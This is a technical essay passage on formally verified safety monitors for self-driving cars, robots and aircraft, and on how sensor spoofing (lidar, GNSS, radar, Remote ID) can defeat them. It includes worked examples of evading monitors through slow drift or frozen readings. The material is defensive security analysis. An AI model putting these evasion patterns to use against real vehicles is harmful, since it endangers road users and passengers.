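Although a ghost can't collide with anything, it can determine which way the aircraft moves. Suppose the intruder 450 ft below reports its altitude correctly, and a ghost appears 100 ft above the aircraft. If the system considers only the ghost, the descent passes the test and again takes the aircraft toward the real intruder. A system that considers both will reject the descent, but every additional ghost rules out more of the remaining options. With enough ghosts above and below, no advisory passes, even if several would have been safe without them.

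The proofs do not cover this situation because they model only one intruder. For several intruders, ACAS X has a separate advisory to level off, which the model by Jeannin and colleagues cannot represent. A theorem about several intruders would need a test that an advisory must pass for every intruder, and a rule for what the system does when no advisory passes.

The defences that Ghazanfari and colleagues list include multilateration, which locates a transmitter from the times its signal reaches several receivers. Other checks measure the signal's strength and direction or look for the aircraft with a camera. These methods compare the reported position with independent evidence. If they can limit the remaining error, they provide the bound Δ that the enlarged test needs, although a wide bound would again cause frequent alerts.

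The survey also lists filters that reject physically impossible tracks, such as one whose altitude jumps by thousands of feet. These filters do not catch a ghost aircraft that moves like an ordinary intruder.

When a report and an independent measurement disagree, treating both positions as possible and requiring an advisory that passes for both is safer than discarding the track. Discarding it would let an attacker hide a real aircraft by making its data inconsistent, much as one false angle-of-attack reading could switch off the 737 MAX's control function. In the altitude example, the positions are 100 ft above and 450 ft below. The descent fails for the lower one, but a climb at 1,500 ft/min passes for both. If at least one of the positions is correct, the one-intruder theorem then guarantees separation from the real aircraft. Like the car that uses the higher of two speed readings, this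 aircraft may make unnecessary manoeuvres, and the rule gives no guarantee when no advisory passes for both positions.

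## Carrying the proof over to a running vehicle

A safety theorem about a hybrid program applies to a vehicle only while the vehicle behaves like the program. Ishii tested whether this held for Autoware using recorded drives. A runtime monitor tests this during the drive and can intervene. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) showed how to derive such monitors from a verified model, along with a proof that they check the right conditions.

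The simplest monitor would watch the safety property itself, but an alarm that goes off when `d > 0` fails goes off at the moment of impact. Watching the invariant `2Bd > v²` is not much better, since a car that has just violated it can no longer stop in time. Mitsch and Platzer therefore compare the vehicle's behaviour with the behaviour the model allows, and react to the first step outside the model. They use three checks:

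| Check | When it runs | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision check (controller monitor) | before the engine or brakes receive a command | whether the model allows this command |
| Motion check (model monitor) | when new readings arrive | whether the model could have moved from the last readings to these |
| Prediction check (prediction monitor) | before the engine or brakes receive a command | whether the car would stay safe if its motion deviated from the model by up to a stated amount |

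### The decision check

The derivation starts from a dL formula:

`⟨ctrl⟩(d = d⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ a = a⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)`

The plus sign marks the values after the software has made its decision. The formula means that at least one run of the model's controller turns the old values into the new ones. Checking this on the road would require searching through possible runs, so KeYmaera X uses a proof to remove the program from the formula in advance. Choices become "or", tests become conditions, and assignments become equations, which leaves only arithmetic to evaluate.

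For the one-obstacle car, in the version that may choose any acceleration between `-B` and `A` when its guard holds, these steps give

```
v ≥ 0 ∧ d⁺ = d ∧ v⁺ = v ∧ t⁺ = 0 ∧
(  a⁺ = -B
 ∨ (-B ≤ a⁺ ∧ a⁺ ≤ A ∧ 2Bd > v² + (A + B)(Aε² + 2vε)) )
```

along with the model's assumptions about the constants. The condition `v ≥ 0` comes from the domain of the plant, and the three equations make sure that the software resets its clock and leaves its measurements alone. The command must either be full braking or satisfy the guard. If the check fails, the car discards the command and brakes.

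In the earlier crash example, the car has `A = B = ε = 1` and is travelling at 10 m/s, 60 m from the obstacle. Suppose a bug makes its software request full acceleration. With a true speed reading, the decision check rejects the command and the car stops in time. With the false reading of 9 m/s, the check approves the command and the car crashes, as it did without a monitor. The check protects against faulty software, but it uses the same readings as that software, so it repeats any mistake they cause.

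The prediction check has the same weakness. It allows for weak brakes or a slippery road after the decision, but it starts its prediction from the false speed. It would prevent this crash only if that allowance happened to be large enough to cover the speed error too.

### The motion check

The motion check compares successive readings. If the car has been accelerating at `a` for a time `t`, the model allows only

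`v⁺ = v + at ∧ d⁺ = d - vt - at²/2 ∧ 0 ≤ t ∧ t ≤ ε ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ v⁺ ≥ 0`

where `d` and `v` are the previous readings and `d⁺` and `v⁺` the new ones. Real measurements never satisfy such equations exactly, so a usable check needs a tolerance.

This check can detect spoofing. At 10 m/s the gap to a standing obstacle should shrink by 10 m in a second. If the reading grows by 30 m instead, it is 40 m away from the prediction, far outside any sensible tolerance. The following run uses the same car, with a distance sensor that reports 40 m too much from the first second onwards:

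| Time (s) | True distance (m) | Reading (m) | Predicted reading (m) | Motion check | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | | | holds 10 m/s |
| 1 | 90 | 130 | 90 | fails | brakes for one cycle |
| 2 | 80.5 | 120.5 | 120.5 | passes | holds 9 m/s |
| 9 | 17.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | passes | brakes, and hits the obstacle at 6.8 m/s |

The alarm comes in time, because after one second the car has 90 m left and needs only 50 m to stop. But the check compares only two readings at a time, and the false readings after the jump are consistent with each other, so the check passes again. A car that then resumes normal driving will crash, so the fallback has to stay active until other evidence shows that the sensor is working.

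An attacker can also avoid the alarm by changing the reading gradually, so that each step stays within the tolerance. How easy this is depends on the size of the tolerance and on what the check compares. An experiment with a small robot provides realistic numbers for both.

### From a formula to machine code

The formulas above use real numbers, and a processor has only finitely many digits. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, built a chain of tools that closes this gap automatically:

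1. KeYmaera X checks the proof of the model and generates a sandbox, a hybrid program that applies the decision check to each command from untrusted control software, replaces rejected commands with the fallback, and applies the motion check to new readings. The sandbox comes with its own safety proof.
2. Intervals of 32-bit integers replace the real numbers. A comparison between intervals can be true, false or unknown, and the sandbox treats "unknown" as a failed check. Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL, another theorem prover, that this substitution is sound.
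3. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, translates the sandbox into machine code for ARM or x64 processors.

An independent program rechecks the KeYmaera X proofs, which takes 6.5 seconds for the robot example. One still has to trust the arithmetic solver, the cores of the other two provers, a small parser, and the memory protection that keeps the untrusted software away from the sandbox.

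The guarantee depends on which check fails. If the decision check fails, the unsafe command has not yet reached the motors, and the fallback is provably safe. If the motion check fails, the physical world has already deviated from the model, so the sandbox leaves its control loop and reports a violation. Anything the vehicle does after that is best effort, with no guarantee of safety.

The theorem also assumes that the sensing function returns the true values of the physical quantities. The user writes the device driver behind this function. A spoofed distance sensor violates the assumption even if the driver's code is correct, because the driver passes on the false reading.

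Bohrer and colleagues tested the sandbox on a GoPiGo3, a small robot with two motors and a laser distance sensor accurate to within 3 cm. It drives at up to 25 cm/s and stops almost instantly, so the model sets its speed directly. With a control period of 0.22 s, the robot may drive if the obstacle is at least 5.5 cm away. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle. A correct controller drove it close to the obstacle without the sandbox intervening. A faulty controller sped up near the obstacle, but the sandbox overrode it at about 4.6 cm and the robot stopped at about 2.6 cm. The robot also stopped for an approaching obstacle and followed one that moved away. In simulations, large sensor disturbances and an obstacle that drove at the robot both set off the motion check. None of the tests used sensor readings chosen to mislead the robot.

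Such readings would have been easy to find. The robot's motion check is

`0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ d⁺ ≥ v(ε - t⁺)`

The check on the new distance requires it to be large enough for the rest of the control period, and the required distance is at most 5.5 cm. The check doesn't use the previous distance. This is sufficient for the safety proof, because a gap that is larger than expected does no harm if it is real. It also lets the robot follow a receding obstacle without false alarms. But a spoofed gap that grows by 30 cm, or by 30 m on a car with a similar check, passes too. An attacker can also keep the reading constant. If the sensor keeps reporting 75 cm while the robot drives at full speed, both checks pass in every cycle and the robot hits the obstacle after three seconds.

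A designer who wants the motion check to detect spoofing therefore has to add a two-sided comparison with the predicted distance, which is not needed for the safety proof alone. Unless the model includes moving obstacles, this comparison raises a false alarm whenever a real obstacle moves away.

The project's web page, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, lists later work on waypoint-following robots and a new foundation in hybrid games that supports a wider range of models.

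### Monitors for imperfect sensors

Even a two-sided check would miss the frozen reading on this robot. The robot moves at most 5.5 cm in one control period. Each reading may be off by 3 cm in either direction, so the change between two correct readings can differ from the predicted change by up to 6 cm. A frozen reading differs from the prediction by at most 5.5 cm, so it falls within that tolerance.

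*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the monitors to sensors with a known maximum error `Δ`. Its pairwise check passes if, according to the model, some true value within `Δ` of the last reading could have led to some true value within `Δ` of the new one. The controller's decision, however, must be safe for every true value within `Δ` of the reading, so its guard needs a wider margin.

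If the sensor's error never exceeds `Δ`, the controller meets this requirement, and the check passes, then the loop invariant holds for the true values as well as the readings. The theorem therefore also covers sensor attacks that stay within `Δ`, as the proofs for ground robots do. But it assumes a "non-faulty" sensor, and an attacker who pushes the error past `Δ` makes the sensor faulty. Mitsch and Platzer leave fault detection and outlier removal to sensor fusion, the software that combines several sensors.

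The pairwise check allows the reading to drift away from the true value over time. After `n` steps, the true value may differ from the value the model predicted at the start by up to `2Δ(n + 1)`. In one example, an aircraft measures the constant speed of an intruder with an error of up to 0.1. The readings begin to drift in the sixth time step, but the alarm sounds only in the eighth, when the reading changes by more than 0.2 in a single step.

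Their remedy is a rolling estimate, which carries the range of possible true values from one cycle to the next. Each new range contains only the values that agree with both the new reading and the old range after the predicted motion. For the robot with the frozen reading, the ranges are as follows:

| Time (s) | Reading (cm) | Range from this reading (cm) | Range predicted from the past (cm) | Values left (cm) |
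|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 72 to 78 | | 72 to 78 |
| 0.22 | 75 | 72 to 78 | 66.5 to 72.5 | 72 to 72.5 |
| 0.44 | 75 | 72 to 78 | 66.5 to 67 | none |

The alarm sounds after two cycles, when the robot has driven 11 cm and still has 64 cm left.

A slower drift can get past the rolling estimate, but if the robot's motion is known exactly, the attacker can shift the readings by only 6 cm in total before the range becomes empty. The first, genuine reading may already have been 3 cm too high, so the largest undetected error is 9 cm. A robot whose guard allows for 9 cm would be safe even if an attacker could send any distance, provided the attack started after one genuine reading. This is a hand calculation, not a theorem from the paper, and it goes beyond the assumption that the sensor is not faulty.

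In practice the motion is not known exactly. If the robot measures its speed only to within 1 cm/s, the predicted range has to widen in both directions, and the undetected error can grow by another 2 cm every second, reaching as much as 29 cm after ten seconds. The speed must also come from a source the attacker cannot control, because someone who controls both speed and distance can make the two agree. If the distance was already false when the obstacle first came into view, and the offset stays constant, the rolling estimate cannot reveal the error.

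KeYmaera X generated monitors that account for sensor error for all five systems that Mitsch and Platzer tried. The largest monitor, for a ground robot that avoids obstacles, took about half an hour to generate on a laptop-class processor. It contains almost 11,000 arithmetic and logical operations, because an attempt to simplify it ran out of time. All the difficult computation happens before the vehicle moves, so the vehicle only has to evaluate a formula while running.

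They measured the monitor's accuracy in simulation for three of the systems. For the aircraft, 100% of the steps the monitor passed were acceptable, but it passed only 81% of the acceptable steps. For a water tank, both figures were about 93 to 94%, so the monitor passed some unacceptable steps. The simulations drew the sensor errors at random and independently in each step. An attacker would choose errors that add up, so these figures are a poor guide to performance under spoofing.

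### Learned controllers

The decision check does not depend on how the software chooses a command, so it can also guard a controller that nobody could verify directly. Platzer describes how he and Fulton applied this in 2018 to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that lead to a high reward. The simplest method is to train the controller without the check and add it afterwards. The check then rejects commands that the controller learned to rely on, and the vehicle may drive worse than it did in training.

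Alternatively, the check can run during training. The learner then gets immediate feedback on unsafe commands, without having to cause a crash and trace it back to an earlier decision. This made learning significantly faster in experiments, and the resulting controller is provably safe if training starts from a safe controller. However, the learner may come to depend on being corrected. In a third method, for situations the model doesn't cover, a numerical version of the monitor measures how far the system has departed from the model, and the reward steers the system back.

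All three methods assume that the measured state of the world is correct. If the true speed is 10 m/s but the decision check receives 9 m/s, it allows the same fatal acceleration whether the controller is a learned policy or a hand-written rule. Training in simulation with false readings might teach a controller to discount them, but the safety guarantee comes from the check, which would still accept them.

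Fulton and Platzer's 2019 follow-up handles uncertainty about the physics by starting with several candidate models and allowing only actions that are safe in all of them. When a model's prediction turns out to be wrong, the system discards that model. This is provably safe if one of the candidates is correct and the observations are true. The method may even give a spoofing attacker a new opportunity, because false observations can contradict the correct model and lead the system to discard it.

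Suppose the car brakes at 4 m/s² in one candidate model and at 6 m/s² in the other, and the brakes really deliver 4. During a braking manoeuvre, an attacker makes the speed reading fall at 6 m/s². The system discards the correct model and from then on uses only the weaker guard. With `A` = 2 and `ε` = 0.1, that guard requires 36.0 m at 20 m/s instead of 53.0 m. If the obstacle is 36.1 m away, the car may accelerate for one period and will then hit the obstacle at about 11.6 m/s, even though every reading since the braking manoeuvre has been true. A designer could reduce the risk that a temporary attack does such permanent damage by letting only trusted sensors eliminate a model.

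Developers can also prove before deployment that a neural network will pass the decision check. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn the conditions from a dL proof into a specification for the network, then prove that its output meets the specification for every relevant input. The dL theorem then covers the network for an unlimited time, without a decision check on board. For neural networks that issue vertical collision avoidance advisories, they proved some scenarios safe and identified the regions that contain counterexamples in others. The proof assumes that the network's inputs, such as relative altitude and climb rate, are correct. It does not cover the camera or radar that produces them, so a vehicle that relies on such a proof still needs a motion check to detect readings that jump.

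### What a fallback needs when the monitor may be deceived

Mitsch and Platzer require every fallback command to pass the decision check too. For the car, full braking always passes as long as the speed reading isn't negative, because the model attaches no guard to it. This helps under attack because the car can brake fully without knowing its speed or distance, so a false reading cannot turn the fallback into a different command. A more elaborate fallback, such as steering into the next lane, would lose this advantage if it used the suspect sensor to find a gap.

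Full braking prevents a collision only if the car can still stop when the braking begins, which requires the physical values to satisfy `2Bd_p > v_p²` at that moment. The monitor can check only the sensed values, so the guard has to allow for the largest error the monitor can miss, which may be much larger than the sensor's specified accuracy. For the small robot with exactly known motion, that error is 9 cm, not 3 cm, so the robot should drive only if the reading is at least 14.5 cm. A more tolerant monitor raises fewer false alarms but requires a wider guard, so the two need to be designed together.

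The fallback must also be safe when only the sensor reading is wrong. An attacker who can make the measured distance jump can trigger the alarm at will, and so choose when the car makes an emergency stop. This causes no collision in the highway model, but on a real road the driver behind may be following too closely. Slower braking would help that driver, but the car would need more room in front, and the guard would have to use the slower braking rate.

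An aircraft cannot stop, so its fallback needs some information about the other aircraft from a source the attacker has not compromised.

*Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (Yan, Kashima and colleagues, 2026) shows how a monitor can use a trusted source that is available only part of the time. The system watches a drone near a no-fly zone. It receives a vulnerable position measurement at every step and a protected one at regular, longer intervals. It updates its running estimate of the drone's position with the protected measurements only. Each vulnerable measurement affects only the current risk assessment, so a false one cannot corrupt later predictions.

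To assess the risk, the monitor considers every measurement error that the attacker could physically cause and that is statistically compatible with the prediction. It then reports the highest probability of intrusion that any of these errors would imply. It does so even when its spoofing detector raises no alarm, because the lack of an alarm doesn't prove that the measurement is true. If no possible error explains the measurement, the monitor reports a risk of 1.

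At each step, the monitor has at most a preset probability of understating the risk. This probabilistic guarantee does not use dL, and it assumes normally distributed noise, a linear model of the drone's motion, and a known bound on the attack. Yan and colleagues tested the monitor in flight with a small quadrotor, but it only warns about another aircraft and does not control one. To apply the same idea to a verified car, one would use only the trusted sensors to compute a range of possible distances and put the lower end of that range into the guard. The safety proof for the widened guard would then apply as long as the true distance stays within the range.

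## Comparing the assumed attack with real ones

The theorems about bounded attacks leave the bound as a symbol, so they hold for an error of 3 cm or 80 m. A designer can always choose a bound large enough to cover a real attack, but a large bound may leave the car unable to drive. At 60 km/h, the car with `A` = 2, `B` = 6 and `ε` = 0.1 may accelerate if the obstacle is more than 25.4 m away. If its distance reading could be 80 m too high, the widened guard requires a reading of more than 105.4 m, which a sensor with a range of 100 m cannot give. The usefulness of a bounded proof for a vehicle therefore depends on how large an error attackers can cause, and in how many sensors.

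### Lidar attacks on moving cars

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues list earlier lidar experiments, in which no car moved faster than 5 km/h. In their own tests, published in 2025, the car reached 60 km/h. On a private road, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing 2 m beside the lane. A laser device at the roadside tracked the lidar from up to 110 m away and erased the pedestrian from its data. With one commercial lidar, the detection software missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away. Without the attack, it detected the pedestrian every time at distances between 10 and 40 m.

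Twenty metres is roughly the braking distance from 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. The car above brakes at 6 m/s² and needs 23.1 m, so if a pedestrian first appeared in its path 20 m ahead, it would hit them at about 6 m/s.

Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses so that they can recognise their own reflections. Sato and colleagues designed a stronger attack for these. The results for one such lidar at 60 km/h look different once one compares them with the detector's ordinary failures:

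| Distance to pedestrian (m) | Missed under attack | Missed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | 50% | 51% |
| 30–40 | 87% | 47% |
| 40–50 | 100% | 30% |
| 50–70 | 100% | 0% |

Between 20 and 30 m, the attack made no measurable difference. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in effectiveness to a weakness in their equipment and describe ways to fix it, so a designer should not assume the limit is permanent.

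They also attacked a small vehicle controlled by Autoware. Without the attack, it stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car the size of an SUV, but under attack it drove into the car at 5 km/h. In another test, it stopped from 15 km/h for a wall that did not exist and stayed there throughout the attack. The false wall requires a lidar with a predictable scan pattern, which many newer models lack. Ishii's model of Autoware takes the planned path as given, so the crash does not contradict his proof.

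Attackers can also spoof lidar without lasers. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes an electromagnetic attack on a lidar mounted on a car moving at less than 10 km/h. The attack hid a nearby car in 87.2% of 500 frames when the two cars drove close together, and in 83.5% of 200 frames when the angle between them kept changing, but only within 4 m. According to *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), ordinary mirrors can add and remove objects without a transmitter. Attacks can also affect an area much larger than one pedestrian. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) cites an attack that altered 99% of the points within an 83° sector.

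When the nearest obstacle disappears from the sensor data, the software plans as if the road were clear to the end of the sensor's range. If that range is 100 m and a pedestrian is 20 m away, the distance is wrong by 80 m. The worked examples for bounded errors used bounds of 2 m for a ground robot and 3 cm for a small robot's laser sensor. Only the unbounded definition fits an attack that hides an obstacle, and no controller that relies on a single distance sensor can both drive normally and stay safe under an unbounded attack on that sensor.

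The unbounded definition is stronger than the real attacks in one respect, because it lets the attacker succeed in every control cycle. If failures were independent from frame to frame, an attack that works 87.2% of the time would hide a car for ten frames in a row only about a quarter of the time, and one that works 96% of the time would do so about two thirds of the time. A controller that brakes after a single detection would then often escape the attack. However, failures may come in clusters, so a designer cannot assume that a true reading will arrive in time.

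### Satellite signals and the edge of the lane

Most self-driving cars combine satellite navigation with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, and with lidar scans matched to a map. They usually do this with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position from the inertial data, then moves that prediction part of the way towards each new satellite or lidar position. The filter moves the prediction further when the prediction is less certain or the new reading is more precise.

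Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested whether this protects a car from satellite spoofing. They chose the filter in Baidu's Apollo, a system that ran robotaxis in China at the time and located the car to within about 5 cm in normal operation. They first searched for the largest sideways error that spoofing could cause on a recorded drive. The error stayed below 50 cm in 71% of the results. A car must be off by more than 0.9 m to leave the road and by 2.4 m to enter the oncoming lane, so the filter usually helped.

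But in a few results the error exceeded 2 m. When the filter's estimate was uncertain, the false satellite position gained so much weight that the filter began to reject the lidar, and the error then grew exponentially. Shen and colleagues designed an attack that waits for such moments and tried it on six recorded drives. With the best settings for each drive, within two minutes it pushed the estimate off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. Success took less than 35 seconds on average. When the attacker had to find the settings beforehand, the rates fell to 84.2% and 80.7%.

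These figures come from recorded sensor data, and no real car left the road. Shen and colleagues also checked what happens when the car reacts to the false position, and the success rates changed by less than 4%. They point out that obstacle detection does not prevent this kind of error. In designs like Apollo's, the position estimate alone determines whether the car is in its lane.

The one-obstacle theorem cannot express the danger because its car moves along a line and cannot drift sideways. Mitsch and colleagues' ground robot has a position in the plane, and their theorem allows for an error in that position. An error bound of 2 m would cover a displacement of 0.9 m, but if the car could be 2 m to either side of its estimated position, we could not prove that it is on the road. To stay in its lane, the car needs a bound well below 0.9 m. A bound of 0.5 m would be small enough to be useful,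 but the attack exceeded it in 29% of the results.

### Cameras, radar and the effect of combining sensors

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization against a system that combines several sensors. High success rates against one sensor may therefore exaggerate the danger to a complete vehicle. For example, if an attacker erases an obstacle from the lidar data, the camera may still detect it.

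Camera attacks mostly change what the software recognises. Stickers and projected images can make it miss a vehicle or misread a sign, while lasers and infrared light can distort the image or confuse traffic-light detection. These attacks are hard to sustain while the car moves because distance, angle and lighting keep changing. The car model has no variable for a misread sign, but a false depth estimate, which some stickers and strong lights can cause, corresponds directly to a false `d_s`.

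Radar attacks fit the model better. They can add an object, hide one, shift its apparent distance or falsify its direction. Radar supports automatic emergency braking and blind-spot detection, so these errors affect functions that many drivers already use. According to Zhang and colleagues, hiding an object requires a strong signal, and shifting it smoothly requires the attacker to send false signals continuously.

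Attacks on timing can also cause large distance errors. In a test on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second, and software that combined lidar and camera data missed a vehicle 10 m ahead. They cite attacks that delay detection by more than eight seconds. A car travelling at 20 m/s that relies on an eight-second-old reading overestimates its distance to a stationary obstacle ahead by 160 m, even though the reading was correct when taken.

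Complete systems also contain ordinary features that weaken attacks. For example, Apollo smooths the paths of other vehicles before it predicts their movements, and may make no prediction for an object that barely moves. A proof can use this protection only if the model includes the smoothing.

### Redundant sensors that fail together

The proof for a car with three speed sensors allows any false value on one of them. Suppose a designer applies it to three satellite receivers. One transmitter can give all three the same false position:

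`e := *; p_s1 := p_p + e; p_s2 := p_p + e; p_s3 := p_p + e`

The three receivers report the same false position, so both a majority vote and a median accept it. Against this attack, three receivers are no better than one, and they can be worse, because they outvote a correct fourth position from the lidar.

Engineers often justify redundancy by multiplying probabilities. If each of two receivers fails on one trip in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both will fail on one trip in 100 million. This calculation is invalid when the same false signal causes both failures, because they are no longer independent.

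More antennas can still help if the software compares the directions the signals come from instead of voting on positions. Genuine signals come from satellites in different parts of the sky, while a single spoofer sends all its signals from one place. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) lists comparing signal directions among the defences against sophisticated spoofing.

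Having several lidars does not guarantee that a car can take a majority vote among them either. Lidars interfere with each other when they scan the same area, so Sato and colleagues expect that usually only one covers each part of the scene. An attacker may then need to attack only that one to hide an obstacle. Sato and colleagues also see no great technical difficulty in attacking several lidars at once.

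Sensors that work on different principles are more likely to fail independently, but there are exceptions. Zhang and colleagues describe a physical object, designed by Cao and colleagues, that both a camera and a lidar fail to detect. One sensor may also depend on another. Some lidar software uses satellite positions to correct for the car's own movement, so a false position can distort the lidar data. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this attack is practical because the attacker would need to see the victim's lidar data.

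Sound at the right frequency can make a drone's gyroscope register rotation that isn't there, and identical gyroscopes respond to the same frequency. Flight controllers such as Pixhawk therefore use several inertial units with different resonance frequencies, so that a single tone is less likely to disturb all of them. This kind of redundancy is much closer to what the proof assumes.

### Drones and aircraft

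In a drone swarm, a false reading on one drone can make another crash. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, simulated swarms of drones that share their positions. In one run, an attacker shifted a single drone's GPS reading by a few metres. That drone veered away, and the swarm software steered its neighbour after it to keep the formation together. The neighbour had been flying around an obstacle, but the command to keep formation outweighed the command to avoid the obstacle, and the neighbour crashed. The attack worked with false offsets of 5 m and 10 m.

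The original search tool found such vulnerabilities in 48.8% of the tested cases for one control algorithm and in none for another. An improved tool found them in 60.2% of cases for the first algorithm and 86.5% for the second. These percentages measure how often the tools found a dangerous attack in simulation, so they don't predict how often a real attacker would succeed.

Many defences for single drones ignore errors of up to 10 m, because ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by that much. A designer who bases the bound on such a defence has to use 10 m. A guard would still have prevented the crash in this example, because the neighbour's own position was correct. A check on the neighbour's distance from the obstacle would have rejected the command that caused the crash, whatever the formation required. To prevent collisions between drones, the guard would also have to allow for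 false positions.

An attacker can also falsify what a drone broadcasts about itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires drones to transmit their position and velocity under a system called Remote ID, and the messages are neither encrypted nor authenticated. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Webb, Bjorkman et al., 2026) compares the reported position with the strength of the radio signal. If the two do not match, the method uses at least four receivers to estimate the transmitter's actual position, and other drones avoid a region around that estimate. In simulated package deliveries, this led to fewer near collisions than trusting the broadcasts.

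The region has to be large because signal strength is a coarse measure of distance. In the formula that Webb and colleagues use, an error of 3 decibels changes the estimated distance by a factor of 1.41. A transmitter 100 m away could then appear to be anywhere from 71 to 141 m away. Webb and colleagues choose the region so that the transmitter has less than a set probability of being outside it, whereas a dL theorem would need a limit that always holds.

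Satellite spoofing is common outside experiments. Shen and colleagues cite an investigation that counted 9,883 incidents in Russia since 2016, affecting 1,311 civilian ships. An airliner's flight management system combines satellite positions with inertial and air data to guide the aircraft along its route. A false satellite position can corrupt the combined estimate, and Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend additional inertial and barometric sources as a defence. A barometer can reveal only a false altitude. Inertial sensors can reveal a false horizontal position, but only if the software hasn't already used the satellite data to correct them.

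The following comparison sets the attacks that some of the main proofs allow against these measurements:

| Proof | False readings it allows | Measured attack | Does the proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with three speed sensors | any value on one sensor | one satellite signal deceives all receivers | no, if the sensors share a cause |
| Ground robot with uncertain position | any fixed bound, 2 m in the example | position estimate off by more than 2.4 m | only with a bound too large for a lane |
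| Car with padded speed reading | speed wrong by up to 2 m/s | hidden pedestrian, distance wrong by tens of metres | no |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | none | false drone positions | no |

### Turning a detector's threshold into a bound

A designer who wants to justify a bound can start from a spoofing detector. Suppose it raises an alarm whenever a reading differs from some reference by more than `τ`, and the reference itself is never wrong by more than `r`. As long as there is no alarm,

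`|sensed - true| ≤ |sensed - reference| + |reference - true| ≤ τ + r`

so the guard can use `o = τ + r`. The argument fails if the attacker can influence the reference. The guard must also allow for the time between the alarm and the vehicle's response, because the error can keep growing until then.

The detector that Shen and colleagues describe as one of the most widely used for Kalman filters is the chi-squared test. It squares the difference between the reading and the prediction, divides by the expected variance, and usually rejects the reading if the result exceeds 3.841. For a single coordinate, this means that the filter accepts readings within 1.96 standard deviations of the prediction. The distance in metres depends on how certain the filter is:

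| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the prediction (m) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Standard deviation of the satellite reading (m) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Largest difference accepted (m) | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Share of the difference added to the estimate | 20% | 80% |
| Largest shift from one false reading (m) | 0.09 | 0.70 |

The numbers are illustrative, but they show why an attacker targeting Apollo waits until the filter is uncertain. One reading can then move the estimate eight times as far, even though the threshold is still 3.841. To put a fixed bound on that movement, a designer would have to stop or slow the car whenever the filter's uncertainty exceeds a limit.

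Even a shift of 0.09 m per reading adds up, because the filter compares each new reading with an estimate that earlier false readings have moved. Only another sensor can correct the estimate. Suppose a correct lidar position follows every satellite reading, and both uncertainties stay fixed at the "certain" values. If the lidar's standard deviation is 0.1 m, it removes half the error each time, and the error never exceeds 0.18 m. If the standard deviation is 0.4 m, perhaps because the street has few distinctive features, the lidar removes only 6%. After 13 readings, the estimate is 0.81 m from the true position. The correct lidar reading then fails the chi-squared test, and the filter discards it. After two more false readings, the error is almost 1 m.

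In this simplified calculation, the attacker can take over whenever the filter treats the lidar as less precise than the satellite receiver. If the designer can guarantee that the filter always treats the lidar as more precise, the same arithmetic gives a bound. A real filter updates its uncertainties after every reading, so a proof would have to include them as variables. The proof would also have to show that the lidar's stated precision is correct on every road where the car may drive.

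### Why slow drift is hard to rule out

*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) gives the example of a false offset of 10 m, which an attacker can introduce in one jump or in ten steps of 1 m. A detector that flags sudden changes of more than 2 m catches the jump but none of the steps.

A better detector accumulates evidence over time. The method in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) compares the movement implied by satellite positions with the movement measured on board, and uses a neural network to track how the difference develops. On two of three sets of real driving data, it had the highest F1 scores of the models compared, 0.95 and 0.98. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacked readings detected, and a perfect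 detector scores 1. On one of these sets, the method detected both transitions to an attack within four sampling steps.

Such a score measures performance on recorded attacks, so it does not provide a bound. A new attacker could choose a slower drift than any in the data. The proof needs the largest error that any drift can cause before the alarm, and the fastest drift does not necessarily cause it. A drift of 1 m/s that the detector catches after half a second causes an error of 0.5 m, while a drift of 2 cm/s that goes undetected for a minute causes an error of 1.2 m.

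Inertial sensors are an attractive reference because a radio signal does not change what they measure. However, the software has to add up their measurements to obtain a position, so small errors grow. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration causes a position error of 0.5 m after 10 seconds and 6.1 m after 35 seconds. If the detector tolerates a difference of 0.3 m, the bound `τ + r` reaches 0.9 m after 11 seconds. The car would need another trustworthy position at least that often. Without one, a drift as slow as the average attack on Apollo could move the car into the oncoming lane while staying within the tolerance.

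The lidar could provide that position, but attackers can also make the lidar's estimate drift. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) showed that false laser points can shift a lidar-based position even in places with many distinctive features, where earlier attacks often failed. They detect the attack by comparing the lidar with inertial sensors. If a car checks its satellite receiver against its lidar and its lidar against its inertial sensors, a proof would have to state which of the three an attacker can falsify at the same time, and for how long.

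## Judging what has been verified in vehicles now in service

A city official, an insurer or a fleet buyer who asks whether a vehicle is safe rarely receives a hybrid program. They are more likely to hear that the vehicle is "formally verified", "certified" or "independently audited". Five questions, in this order, help to find out what such a claim covers:

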